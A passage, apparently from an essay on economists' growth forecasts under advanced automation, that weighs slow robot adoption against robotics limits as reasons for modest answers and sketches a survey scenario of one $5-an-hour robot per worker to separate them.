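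People might keep those service jobs because customers prefer human workers, because robots are too expensive or because firms have not yet adopted them. The scenario rules out only one common explanation, that robots can't do the housework and cleaning that many of these jobs involve.

The written reasons therefore point most strongly to slow adoption, and they give some support to Shulman's charge about robotics. To separate the two, a survey would have to specify how many robots firms are using and what the robots cost. For example, it could describe an economy with one working robot for every human worker, where the robots can do any job for $5 an hour, and ask for the fastest growth over any later five-year period. An economist who still answered 3.5% couldn't blame slow adoption or clumsy robots, and would have to explain what else stops the number of robots from growing.
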